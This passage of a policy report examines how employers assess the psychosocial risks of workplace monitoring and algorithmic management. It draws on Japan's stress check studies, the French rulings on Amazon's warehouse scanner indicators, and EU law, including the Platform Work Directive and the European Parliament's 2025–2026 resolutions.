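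Kawamura avoids both problems by using the 50-employee threshold. The law required the check only at workplaces with at least 50 employees, so the study compares workplaces on either side of that threshold, before and after December 2015, with the same difference-in-differences method as the support centre. It covers workplaces with 20 to 80 employees and uses government surveys and nearly a million wage records. Employers above the threshold already had other duties, such as appointing a company doctor, but those date from the 1970s, and the comparison over time removes any effects that stayed constant.

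The law raised the share of employers running the check by 38 percentage points in 2016 and 46 points in 2018, and employers also gave managers and staff more mental health training. It had few other detectable effects. The share of workers reporting stress rose by 2.3 points from 59.5%, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and the share reporting stress from the amount or difficulty of work fell by 0.3 points from 32.2%. Overtime and days worked barely changed. Sick leave for mental illness rose by 0.06 points from 0.2%, which Kawamura suggests may mean that employers were finding more cases.

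Kawamura calls the results highly preliminary, and they do not cover the large firms that have the most health staff. Still, the study is the best available test of the legal duty itself, and it found no benefit.

The two Japanese results can be reconciled. In Imamura and colleagues' sample, 65 of the 1,074 workers who took the check, or 6%, also saw an improvement activity. Even if that activity reduced distress by 1.5 points, the average gain across everyone who took the check would be 0.09 points on a 45-point range, too small for a national survey to detect. Kawamura's finding is therefore compatible with the idea that changing the work helps, but it is evidence against the hope that a compulsory survey will lead employers to make such changes. It is also evidence against training, which many employers offered.

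### Evidence from Europe and from workplace trials

EU employers have a general duty to assess health risks. Unlike Japan's stress check, European practice assesses the job through anonymous surveys. In the 2014 wave of ESENER, EU-OSHA's survey of employers, only 33% of EU workplaces with at least 20 workers had an action plan to prevent work-related stress, as the trade magazine ISHN reported, and 41% of workplaces said they lacked information on how to assess these risks. Country figures vary widely. ERR News' *Only 13.5% of organizations in Estonia have action plan* gives figures of 56.6% for Sweden and 71.3% for Finland.

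The latest wave of EU-OSHA's survey, in 2024, covered more than 41,000 workplaces in 30 countries. EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* reports that the share of workplaces where employees helped design measures against psychosocial risks fell from 61% in 2019 to 55%. But 43% now cover digital technologies in their risk assessments, so they would have something to build on when assessing an AI tool. Workers see less of this than their employers do. In an EU survey of workers from the same year, 29% were unaware of any measures to prevent work-related stress, according to The Brussels Times' *EU workforce grows, but representation gaps and high stress remain*.

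In 2004, Britain's safety regulator introduced the Management Standards, a method for assessing the causes of stress at work. Imamura and colleagues cite an evaluation that used national surveys up to 2010 and found that workers felt better prepared for change and better supported by managers. These are improvements in working conditions rather than health. Because the evaluation compared Britain only with itself over time, it cannot separate the effect of the standards from that of other events in those years, including a financial crisis, or isolate what inspectors contributed.

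Trials give better evidence on what happens inside a workplace. Two randomised trials, which Imamura and colleagues summarise, gave workers their own results from a stress survey or online screening, and neither improved mental health. Trials that changed the work itself have had more encouraging but mixed results. *Workplace interventions that aim to improve employee health and well-being*, a systematic review, includes one at a Japanese factory where 348 workers attended a series of workshops and chose three improvements to make, with 918 others as the comparison group. Depressive symptoms improved in departments where at least half of the staff took part. The researchers did not assign workers at random, and departments with high participation may have had better managers to begin with.

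In a randomised trial among 434 Japanese hospital staff, the staff identified examples of good practice and applied them over six months. According to *Workplace interventions focusing on how to plan, organize and design the work*, support from colleagues improved and goals became more realistic, but mental health did not change. The trial may have been too short, or the changes too modest, to affect it.

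It is harder to say whether the survey adds anything to the changes. Imamura and colleagues compare two randomised trials of participatory programmes. Job performance improved in the one that began with a stress survey and included supervisor training, planning workshops and follow-up, but not in the other, which had no stress survey. A survey may well help people pick the right problem, but the two programmes differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show this.

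### Objections and replies

Most of the Japanese evidence supports critics who call the method paperwork. *集団報告会を通じて管理監督者の困難感を喚起し個別の相談に結び付ける事例*, a case report from Kitasato University, describes a manufacturer with about 1,400 staff that had outsourced its survey for years and made little use of the departmental results. The company then turned the presentation of results into a discussion with managers, offered them individual advice and made some inexpensive changes. Defenders can fairly say that the method was never meant to stop at the report, and that Japan made the survey compulsory when it should have mandated the group analysis and improvements that follow. The ministry's *第１回検討会における主な意見* (2024) records that some members of a government panel argued for making group analysis and workplace improvement a duty, while others pointed to the cost for employers. A duty to improve would probably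 help, but employers could also meet it only on paper. Tsutsumi and colleagues found that many of the improvements employers listed were explanations of the results to management.

Another complaint is that the programme treats the person and leaves the job alone. But the questionnaire does identify people at higher risk of falling ill, who need help now, whatever happens to their department. In a study of 14,718 workers at a financial company, which Tsutsumi and colleagues review, highly stressed men were 8.7 times as likely as other men to start a mental health absence of a month or more in the following year, and highly stressed women were 3.7 times as likely as other women. This does not show that the programme prevents absences. Tsutsumi and colleagues found no study of whether the interviews work, and fewer than one worker in 200 has an interview, so they could hardly make much difference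 nationally.

Fear of being identified probably distorts the answers. Kawamura cites a ministry survey in which only 80% of respondents said they answered honestly. European-style anonymous surveys reduce this fear but make it impossible to offer help to a particular person. Group averages like the support centre's are enough to evaluate an AI tool. Anonymity will be hardest in small workplaces, since a firm with nine employees cannot see even its overall average without everyone's consent.

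BusinessEurope (2025), which represents European employers, makes the more basic objection that psychosocial risks lack a clear definition and that mental ill-health has many causes. This is true, and it makes national statistics nearly useless for judging the programme. Japan's compensation authorities recognised 472 work-related mental disorders in fiscal 2015 and a record 1,055 in fiscal 2024, according to 生地's *ストレスチェック制度について*, a labour office presentation. The rise may reflect worse working conditions, or more people knowing that they could claim. However, an employer can lower an impossible target without first establishing what caused anyone's depression.

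### What a good assessment might achieve

Small effects can still be worthwhile across a large workforce. Suppose 14.2% of workers are highly distressed, the same as the share of highly stressed workers in the first-year survey, and that distress follows a bell curve. If better working conditions shifted the whole curve by Imamura and colleagues' 0.14 standard deviations, the share would fall to about 11.3%, or 29 fewer people in every 1,000. That would be a good result for a software change and some extra staff, but the figure is optimistic because it takes an uncertain estimate at face value and assumes that everyone benefits. If the changes reach only 6% of workers, the reduction falls to about two people in every 1,000.

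Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the action taken after the assessment, while measurement is useful for finding the hazard and checking that exposure has fallen. For an AI tool, it is also better to promise lower exposure than better health. The support centre's logs and surveys can show whether agents have regained some control, but they probably can't show a fall in depression among 200 people, even if there is one. An employer that surveys the agents and then offers them a course on coping with stress is copying the part of the Japanese programme with the least evidence behind it. The budget for changing the software, the targets or the staffing should be in place before the questionnaire goes out.

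## Scanner monitoring in Amazon's French warehouses

In December 2023 CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, mainly for using scanners to monitor its workers too closely. Two years later the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the three indicators CNIL had banned were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. Both bodies were applying privacy law. Amazon also has a duty under safety law to assess how the work affects people's health, and it would have to ask different questions about the scanners to do so.

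### What the scanners recorded

Workers who receive, store, pick or pack goods carry handheld scanners that give instructions and read barcodes. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes software that turned each scan into indicators of the worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, how many items the worker had scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. Amazon told CNIL that it tracked 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on CNIL's decision.

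The disputed indicators were simple time thresholds. They timed and scored work and drew managers' attention to individual workers, as algorithmic management does, so there is no need to settle whether they count as AI.

| Indicator or practice | How it worked | Amazon's reason | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one during storage | Very fast scans suggest stock errors or unsafe handling | Unlawful, because it followed people to the second | Lawful, because it flagged possible errors and set no speed |
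| "Idle time" | Flagged a scanner that was inactive for ten minutes or more | The worker may have a technical fault, need help or be taking an unauthorised break | Unlawful, because workers might have to justify any pause | Lawful, because it ignored shorter pauses and left legal breaks alone |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | Flagged gaps of one to ten minutes around breaks and the start or end of a shift | Supervisors cannot check in person that thousands of people are at their stations | Unlawful, for the same reason as idle time | Lawful, because it covered only short periods around breaks |
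| Retention | Kept all the data for 31 days | Coaching, reassignment, planning and evaluation | Excessive | Excessive |

The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator penalised workers for scanning items less than 1.25 seconds apart, although its name suggests a device for speeding them up. A worker would have to scan more than 2,880 items an hour (3,600 seconds ÷ 1.25) to trigger it on every scan, so it can hardly have set anyone's pace.

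The weekly comparison matters more for pace. If a worker's performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next, or idle time built up, Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining. For example, a drop from an average of 100 items an hour to 89 would trigger a letter. A good week therefore raised the standard for the next, and workers who noticed this had a reason not to work too fast. Wolters Kluwer also reports that disciplinary sanctions followed such letters, and that a single day of underperformance could lead to retraining.

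CNIL inspected the system in November 2019 at warehouses in Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. The two sites then had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. Amazon's French warehouses as a whole had 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers that year.

### The fine and the appeal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an employer use personal data for a "legitimate interest" if the workers' own interests do not outweigh it. The employer must also use only the data the purpose requires (data minimisation). CNIL accepted that Amazon's tight delivery schedules could justify the scanners, but objected to the three indicators and to keeping a month of detailed records on everyone. It argued that supervisors could use live data to help or move a struggling worker, and that weekly statistics for each person would be enough for planning and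 appraisal.

In setting the fine, CNIL considered that the system put several thousand workers under "continuous pressure" and that this contributed directly to Amazon's profits. It also penalised the company for failing to inform temporary workers properly until April 2020, and for video surveillance with inadequate notices and a weak, shared password.

Amazon disagreed with the decision. Insurance Journal (2024) quotes a spokesperson who called warehouse management systems "industry standard" and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. During the investigation, the company had promised to drop the Stow Machine Gun indicator, raise the inactivity thresholds to 30 minutes and cut retention to seven days. These promises did not prevent the fine because none of the changes were in place when CNIL inspected. Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*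 (2024) reported the appeal that March.

ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from a network of European administrative courts, summarises the Conseil d'État's ruling of 23 December 2025. The court found that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required, and did not excessively infringe workers' privacy or their right to working conditions that respect their health and safety. It also found that keeping all the indicators for 31 days, for a range of purposes, breached the minimisation principle.

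PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that Amazon could not show why it needed each indicator for the full month, and that the court called this serious negligence. The court rejected Amazon's argument that CNIL had failed to explain the size of the fine, and refused to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Amazon did not contest the findings on temporary workers and video surveillance.

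CNIL and the court disagreed largely about what workers were exposed to. CNIL focused on supervisors' ability to question any pause, while the court focused on when each indicator appeared. The ten-minute threshold looks generous, but supervisors could also see the time of every scan. Workers who know that, or who have never been told the threshold, may well act as if every pause counts. CNIL relied on inspections and complaints, and the court relied on the design of the indicators. Asking a representative sample of workers whether they felt free to stop for three minutes would have addressed the effect on workers directly.

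### The employer's duty to assess all risks

Framework Directive 89/391/EEC, adopted in 1989, is the basis of European workplace safety law. Under Article 6, employers must avoid risks where they can, evaluate the rest and combat them at source. They must also adapt the work to the individual, particularly to relieve "monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate", a description that fits warehouse work. Measures that protect everyone take priority over individual ones.

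The directive also requires employers, under Articles 9 to 11, to assess risks in writing, inform workers, and consult them or their representatives on health and safety. Consultation must cover the planning and introduction of new technology, so it should happen before a scanner system is switched on. Workers can make proposals, but they have no general veto.

The directive does not contain the words "stress" or "psychosocial", but three rulings of the Court of Justice fill most of the gap. In *United Kingdom v Council* (1996), a dispute over the legal basis for limits on working time, the court read "health" and "working environment" broadly and referred to the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. In *Commission v Italy* (2001), it held that an Italian law requiring employers to assess the risks from equipment, chemicals and workplace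 layout was too narrow. Employers have to evaluate all risks, and these change as working conditions and research develop. In *Radiotelevizija Slovenija* (2021), a case about a technician on standby at a remote transmitter, the court stated that this duty extends to certain psychosocial risks, such as stress and burnout.

An employer therefore cannot leave out a scanner's effect on stress because the directive does not mention it. But the judges' interpretation does not list psychosocial hazards, set out a method or limit exposure. It also covers only "certain" psychosocial risks, and employers could dispute which ones. The duty is not absolute either. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the court rejected a complaint that British law broke the directive by requiring employers to protect workers only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Amazon could still argue that keeping stock accurate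 justifies some monitoring, but it would have to assess the monitoring first. Later EU legislation sets more specific duties for delivery and ride platforms.

The French Labour Code requires employers to protect workers' physical and mental health and to assess risks, including those arising from the organisation of work. The employer records the results for each work unit in a single document, the *document unique d'évaluation des risques professionnels*, or DUERP. Firms with at least 11 employees must update it every year, and every employer must update it after a major change in working conditions. Employers must keep each version for 40 years, so that someone who falls ill long afterwards can find out what the employer knew.

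During the first Covid-19 lockdown in 2020, a union took Amazon to court over its precautions, and judges in Nanterre and then Versailles found the company's risk assessment inadequate. Soulier Avocats' *Covid-19 and Amazon* explains that Amazon had to update the DUERP for each French site. The firm's French account of the appeal, *Covid-19 et Amazon*, reports that Amazon had to carry out the assessment with staff and their representatives and include psychosocial risks, in particular the stress of having to keep working during the lockdown. An agreement that Amazon (2020) drew up that May provided for a gradual return to work and for the staff committees to complete their consultation on the risk assessment. Although the case concerned Covid-19 rather than software, it shows that a French court can make psychosocial assessment a practical condition of running a warehouse.

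Employers do not have to publish the DUERP, so it is hard for outsiders to know how Amazon assesses the scanners. The nearest public document is Amazon's *Devoir de Vigilance Plan 2024* (2025), published under a separate law on corporate due diligence. It names workplace health and safety, including mental health, as a priority risk. Its measures include an employee assistance programme, a social worker at each of the eight sites at least one day a week, and rotation between tasks to reduce "psychosocial" risks from repetition. Rotation changes the work, but the other measures mostly help people after the strain has begun. None of the measures it lists against stress changes the indicators, the weekly comparison or the letters.

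The plan also describes a system called Connections, which sends workers a daily question on a computer, a workstation or the handheld scanner. Answering is optional, and managers see only pooled answers. Connections could be a very good source of data on exposure if the questions covered pace and breaks, but some workers will doubt that an answer typed into the device that times them is anonymous.

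Existing surveys do not settle the matter either. The French polling company Ifop (2023) found that 89% of the Amazon employees it surveyed felt safe at work and 81% would recommend working there. UNI Global Union, a federation of unions, commissioned a survey on the effects of monitoring for *La vie dans le panoptique d'Amazon*, covering about 2,000 Amazon workers in eight countries, including France. People can feel safe and recommend a job while having little control over its pace, and a survey commissioned by unions may attract workers with complaints. Neither survey shows what would happen if an employer changed a particular indicator.

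### What a privacy review could see

Article 35 of the GDPR separately requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. European guidelines list nine signs of high risk, and any two are usually enough to require a DPIA. A warehouse scanner system shows at least four, because it scores people, monitors them systematically, operates on a large scale and concerns employees, whom regulators regard as vulnerable because of the employer's power over them.

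A DPIA has four required parts. For the idle-time indicator, they would look roughly like this:

1. **Description.** The scanner reports its last activity, the software flags a gap of ten minutes, and a supervisor sees the flag.
2. **Necessity and proportionality.** The employer has to explain why it needs to know this about each individual, and whether a button for requesting help or a weekly total would do.
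3. **Risks to people.** These could include unfair discipline after a technical fault, disclosure of health problems that lead to long toilet breaks, and stress.
4. **Measures.** The employer could raise the threshold, delete the records sooner or stop using them for discipline.

If the remaining risk is high, the employer must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes. Its duty to seek the views of the people affected is weaker than under safety law, because it applies only "where appropriate". CNIL's list of Amazon's breaches does not include a failure to carry out a DPIA, so the case tests the principles behind the assessment, not the document itself.

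Stress fits into the third part, because the GDPR's preamble covers physical and non-material harm. But the regulation provides no way to measure it, so an assessor can rate stress as "medium" without speaking to any pickers. CNIL reasoned well about pressure, but it relied on the system's design and the complaints it had received. The court also reasoned from the design and reached a different answer. A psychosocial assessment would evaluate the same features differently.

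| Feature | Data protection review | Psychosocial assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly drop of more than 10% | Does the employer need this detail on each person? | How fast do people work, can they keep it up, and do they hold back to protect next week's score? |
| Idle time and latency | Is the threshold proportionate to the purpose? | Can people decide when to pause, and do they skip toilet breaks? |
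| Awareness letters | Is the data accurate, and did workers know about this use? | How many people fear a letter, including those who have never received one? |
| 31 days of records | Is the period longer than the purpose requires? | Do workers believe that a bad day will follow them? |

The Copenhagen questionnaire has scales for work pace, influence at work and control over working time. The last includes a question about whether people can decide when to take a break. The questionnaire has no scale for fear of receiving a letter, so the employer would have to add its own question, as the support centre did for its tool.

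CNIL's preferred remedy, replacing detailed records with weekly statistics for each employee, would remove much personal data but leave Amazon with exactly the figure it needed to detect a 10% drop and send a letter. A privacy officer could approve this change as a clear improvement, yet the worker might notice nothing. Cutting retention from 31 days to seven has the same weakness, although it would give some relief to a worker who fears that supervisors will dig up old mistakes.

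A survey of pace and breaks, in turn, would probably not have found the shared password on the video system or the missing privacy notices.

The two duties can also conflict over records. Studying health effects requires years of exposure data, while data minimisation pushes employers to delete it. Employers can resolve most of this conflict by deleting individual scans quickly and keeping team averages for pace and pauses, which can stay in the DUERP for 40 years. In small teams, averages could still identify individuals, a problem that also arises in Japan.

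Despite the Conseil d'État's ruling, Amazon must still assess the indicators as possible hazards, just as an employer who lawfully runs a noisy press must still measure the noise. Employers must also assess an AI tool for possible hazards even if it has passed a privacy review or the separate assessment that the EU AI Act requires of some deployers.

### Monitoring, stress and health

The wider evidence on algorithmic management is stronger on stress and autonomy than on illness. EU-OSHA found in 2025 that digital tools set the pace of work for 48% of EU workers. This suggests that exposure may be common, but not that the pace is too fast or that an algorithm sets it rather than, say, an email inbox. Research on those questions is limited. A review by PEROSH, a partnership of European occupational safety institutes, covered only 39 studies, though the practice ranges from warehouse scanners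 to taxi apps.

Research on electronic monitoring in general is older and more extensive. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. Monitoring had a small positive correlation with stress (r = 0.11) and practically none with performance (r = −0.01). Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

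A correlation of 0.11 looks negligible, but a standard conversion makes it easier to judge. With equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored people:

difference in standard deviations = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.22 ÷ 0.994 ≈ 0.22

That effect is close to the 0.2 standard deviations that Pejtersen and colleagues suggested as the smallest change that matters for influence at work. It is an average across very different systems, so the harm from a particular system could be greater or absent, depending on how harsh it is. The performance result counts against Amazon's argument that monitoring is necessary for efficiency. But a warehouse could hardly run without scanners to track stock and direct workers to the next shelf. The result applies to the scoring of individuals, which an employer can change while keeping those functions.

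*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes four experiments, with 1,195 participants in total, that compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by humans. In two of them, people came up with ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI watched and told them partway through that they were not producing enough. Those who thought an AI was watching produced fewer ideas and criticised the monitoring more. In one experiment, over 30% criticised the AI, while about 7% criticised the human. People also reported less autonomy under the algorithm in three of the four experiments.

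The fourth experiment is the most useful for employers. In it, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and the algorithm's disadvantage shrank when they learned that its purpose was to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. Amazon gave coaching as one of its purposes, and the awareness letters were formally about retraining, but workers have little reason to believe this if discipline follows some of those letters. The experiments are limited because the sessions were short, some participants only imagined or remembered being monitored, nobody's pay or job was at stake, and the outcomes measured were reactions rather than illness.

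The ILO's 2026 working paper found that safety rules often miss surveillance and loss of autonomy, which are also the effects with the best experimental support. The claim that these effects lead to disease rests on job-strain research, which has weaknesses. Still, it is reasonable to treat the idle-time indicator as a hazard, assess how much control it takes away from workers, and reduce the hazard if the loss is large.

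Amazon's promise to raise the thresholds from ten minutes to 30 would have been a good change to test. The company could have raised them for some teams chosen at random, as the support centre should have done with its tool, and compared those workers' answers on control over breaks with the other teams' answers. The threshold is a software setting, so varying it by team should cost very little.

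## The EU Platform Work Directive and plans to extend its duties

Under EU law, Amazon's duty to assess the stress its scanners cause depends on how judges have interpreted a general safety law that does not mention stress. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, explicitly requires companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, to evaluate the psychosocial risks of the software that manages their workers. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law, and four of the 27 did so. The European Parliament wants a similar duty for every employer, but the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has not yet published a proposal.

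### Article 12 applied to a courier app

The safety rules in Article 12 cover automated monitoring systems, which track or evaluate people's work electronically, and automated decision-making systems, which take or support decisions that significantly affect people, for example on pay, shifts or account suspension. Neither has to use AI, so time thresholds as simple as Amazon's would count. Article 12 also covers any other automated system whose decisions affect platform workers "in any manner".

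Suppose an app employs 1,000 couriers in one country. It allows 15 minutes for a typical order, which involves 3 km of cycling. Each courier has a rating out of 5, and those with 4.5 or more choose their shifts first. The company plans to cut the time allowed to 12 minutes and take 0.1 off a courier's rating for each order they refuse.

Article 12 first requires the company to evaluate the risks, and it names accidents, psychosocial risks and ergonomic risks. Cutting the window by a fifth sounds modest. But a courier may spend four minutes waiting for the food and one minute finding the customer's door, which leaves 10 minutes for riding under the old rule and 7 under the new one:

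old speed = 3 km ÷ 10 minutes = 18 km/h

new speed = 3 km ÷ 7 minutes ≈ 25.7 km/h

The courier would have to ride 43% faster through city traffic. In the EU, the motor on an ordinary e-bike has to cut out at 25 km/h, so even a courier on one would have to pedal hard to keep up.

The refusal rule makes this worse. A courier rated 4.8 can refuse three orders, but a fourth lowers the rating to 4.4 and costs the courier first choice of shifts. Refusing a long ride on an icy evening is one of the few ways couriers can protect themselves, and the company would start penalising it just as the pace goes up. In Karasek's terms, demands rise while control falls, and the threat to future shifts is a loss of what Siegrist calls reward. The directive's preamble similarly links stress and anxiety to more intense work, insecurity and algorithms that leave people little influence over their tasks. *EU Delays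 on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

Next, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are appropriate for these risks in the particular work environment. The freedom to refuse orders gives couriers little protection if refusals affect their shifts. A button for reporting delays helps only if pressing it protects the courier's rating, which the company can check by comparing couriers who pressed it with others who were equally late. The company should also look separately at wet days, hilly districts and slow restaurants, because a citywide average can hide delivery windows that are too short in those conditions.

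The company then has to introduce preventive and protective measures. Article 12 does not rank them, but the Framework Directive, which still applies, puts combating a risk at source ahead of helping individuals cope. The cheapest measure may be to start the clock when the restaurant hands over the food. The window would still be 12 minutes, but the courier would have 11 of them to ride 3 km, which requires about 16 km/h, slower than under the old rule. The company could also drop the refusal penalty, or at least suspend it at night and in bad weather. Helmets and a safe-cycling course are worth having, but they protect individual couriers without reducing the risk at source.

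Article 12 also requires the company to inform and consult the couriers or their representatives, though they have no veto. Under other articles, representatives must receive a full written account of the system before any change that affects working conditions, including its main parameters and how much each one counts. They can bring in an expert, and since the app has more than 250 workers in the country, the company must pay the expert's proportionate costs. Because couriers have no shared workplace to meet in, the company must also give them a private way to contact one another, which it may not monitor.

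Finally, Article 12 forbids platforms from using these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their physical or mental health. This is the strongest part of the article, because a company can break it even after doing the required assessments and consultations. It is also the vaguest, because the directive does not define undue pressure. CNIL and the Conseil d'État examined the same thresholds at Amazon and disagreed about how much pressure the thresholds created. The speed calculation and a survey of the couriers would make the courier case easier for a judge to decide, so the assessment in the first step also produces evidence for applying this prohibition.

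The directive has weaker enforcement for its health rules than for its data rules. Privacy authorities can fine platforms that breach the data rules up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. For breaches of Article 12, which covers health, each country sets its own penalties. Platforms must give workers' representatives their data protection impact assessment, but the statement that they should also share the health evaluation with workers and authorities appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, but Article 12 sets no interval for repeating the health evaluation.

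### Who is left out

Article 12 protects "platform workers", meaning people who have an employment relationship with the platform or whom the law treats as having one. Self-employed couriers get most of the directive's data rights. They can ask for an explanation of an automated decision, only a human may suspend their account, and the platform's systems may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. They have no right to a health assessment or to consultation about new systems because, according to the preamble, EU law reserves those rights for workers. If an employed courier and a self-employed courier work to the same 12-minute window, the platform therefore has to assess the risk only to the employed one.

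The directive tries to bring more people under Article 12's protection. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Automated monitoring counts as evidence, so a rating rule that puts a courier under pressure also supports the courier's claim to be an employee. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. If both figures hold, more than 8 million people could gain this protection, but only after somebody starts proceedings. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

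Some of the people Article 12 doesn't cover probably need it most. Most delivery platforms in France treat their couriers as self-employed. In a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, and over half said they had gone an entire day without a decent meal at least once that year because they lacked money. These figures alone would be almost enough for an assessor using the effort-reward model to identify an imbalance.

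Subcontracting can also obscure who is responsible. The directive requires governments to give people hired through an intermediary the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, has suggested going further and requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support the idea for food delivery. The directive does not cover services that mainly share assets, such as home-rental sites, or sites where private individuals resell goods. It also lets governments allow collective agreements that differ from Article 12, provided the agreements respect the overall protection of platform workers.

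### Four countries met the deadline

Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had transposed the directive by 2 December 2026. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law, and reported that France's labour minister had said the country would be late.

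A directive binds governments and generally gives nobody a claim against a private company until national law implements it. An employed courier in Berlin still has the general right to a risk assessment, but cannot yet sue over "undue pressure" under Article 12. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with a directive on whistleblowers.

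Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The directive bars governments from using it as grounds for reducing protection, but they can give other grounds. No platform has worked under Article 12 for more than a few months, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes how platforms treat workers. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029.

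### Parliament's plan for every employer

Companies outside the platform economy use the same kinds of software. The European Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, cites a survey in which 26.5% of EU workers had their performance monitored by a computer program and 27.4% received their tasks through a computer system. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems* cites EU research with much higher figures, 42% of workers under algorithmic management and 55.5% within five years. The estimates vary mainly because researchers disagree about what to count. Parliament complained that workers managed by such software outside platforms have less protection than platform workers, and asked the Commission to propose a law covering every worker and employer in the EU. The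 request does not bind the Commission.

Recommendation 7, the safety and health part, borrows from Article 12 but is softer in places. Other recommendations make up for some of this.

| Point | Article 12, for platforms | Parliament's recommendations, for all employers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to evaluate | Accidents, psychosocial and ergonomic risks | The same risks, plus undue pressure, as part of the employer's existing safety system |
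| Safeguards | The platform must judge whether they are appropriate | No separate step |
| Action | "Appropriate preventive and protective measures" | "Mitigating actions where appropriate" |
| Limit on use | No undue pressure and no risk to health | Respect for wellbeing and no risk to health |
| Workers' role | Information, consultation and participation | Representatives cooperate in the evaluation; consultation on systems and updates that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or hours |
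| Challenge | No special right to a health review | Workers can ask for a review if they have a justified concern about health |
| Inspection | Left to each country | Labour inspectorates assess the systems' effects on physical and mental health |

The largest loss is the ban on undue pressure, which becomes something for employers to evaluate. Workers gain most from the right to ask for a review, because they could use it to reopen the question after a launch. The resolution would also have employers assess health and safety before any new deployment or significant change. This is the most practical part, but it is in the main text, and Parliament asked the Commission to base its proposal on the recommendations in the annex. A drafter who followed only Recommendation 7 could therefore leave it out.

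At the invented support centre, the call assignment and the tone score would both fall under Parliament's definition of algorithmic management, which reuses the directive's two categories of system. The suggested replies probably would not, since they neither monitor agents nor support decisions about them, even though agents had less influence over how they did their work after the tool arrived. Parliament would also ban the processing of data on workers' emotions, which would rule out the tone score. The EU AI Act already prohibits most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices, so an EU employer should not be using one anyway.

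### The October vote and the Quality Jobs Act

On 6 October 2026 Parliament asked for a second, broader law on psychosocial risks, whatever their cause. The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (2026) reports a vote of 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions. Unlike the December resolution, which starts from the effects of software on people, the October one starts from their working conditions, so it would also cover a support centre whose main problem was two years of unfilled vacancies.

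*Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) describes the central demand as an explicit duty to assess workload, working time, autonomy and role clarity with workers' representatives, and to act on the findings. Small firms would get simplified tools, lighter paperwork and advice before penalties, but would not be exempt. *Burnout* (Erne, 2026) lists other demands, including limits on algorithmic surveillance, risk assessments before major reorganisations and recognition of burnout as an occupational disease.

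The majority was less solid than it appears from the vote count. Votemap's *Stres, psychosociálne riziká a duševné zdravie v práci* shows that the centre-right European People's Party supported the resolution as a whole but sided with three groups further to the right in separate votes that removed four parts of the annex. A future law would also need the party's votes.

The Commission has three months to respond, until early January 2027. Any new rules would come through the Quality Jobs Act. EPRS's *Psychosocial risks, stress and mental health at work* (2026) describes plans to revise two older directives at the same time, one on workplaces and one on display screens. It also describes a two-stage consultation of employers and unions, whose second stage closed on 28 September. The options for psychosocial risks range from non-binding guidance to legislation, and EPRS expected the proposal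 in the last quarter of 2026.

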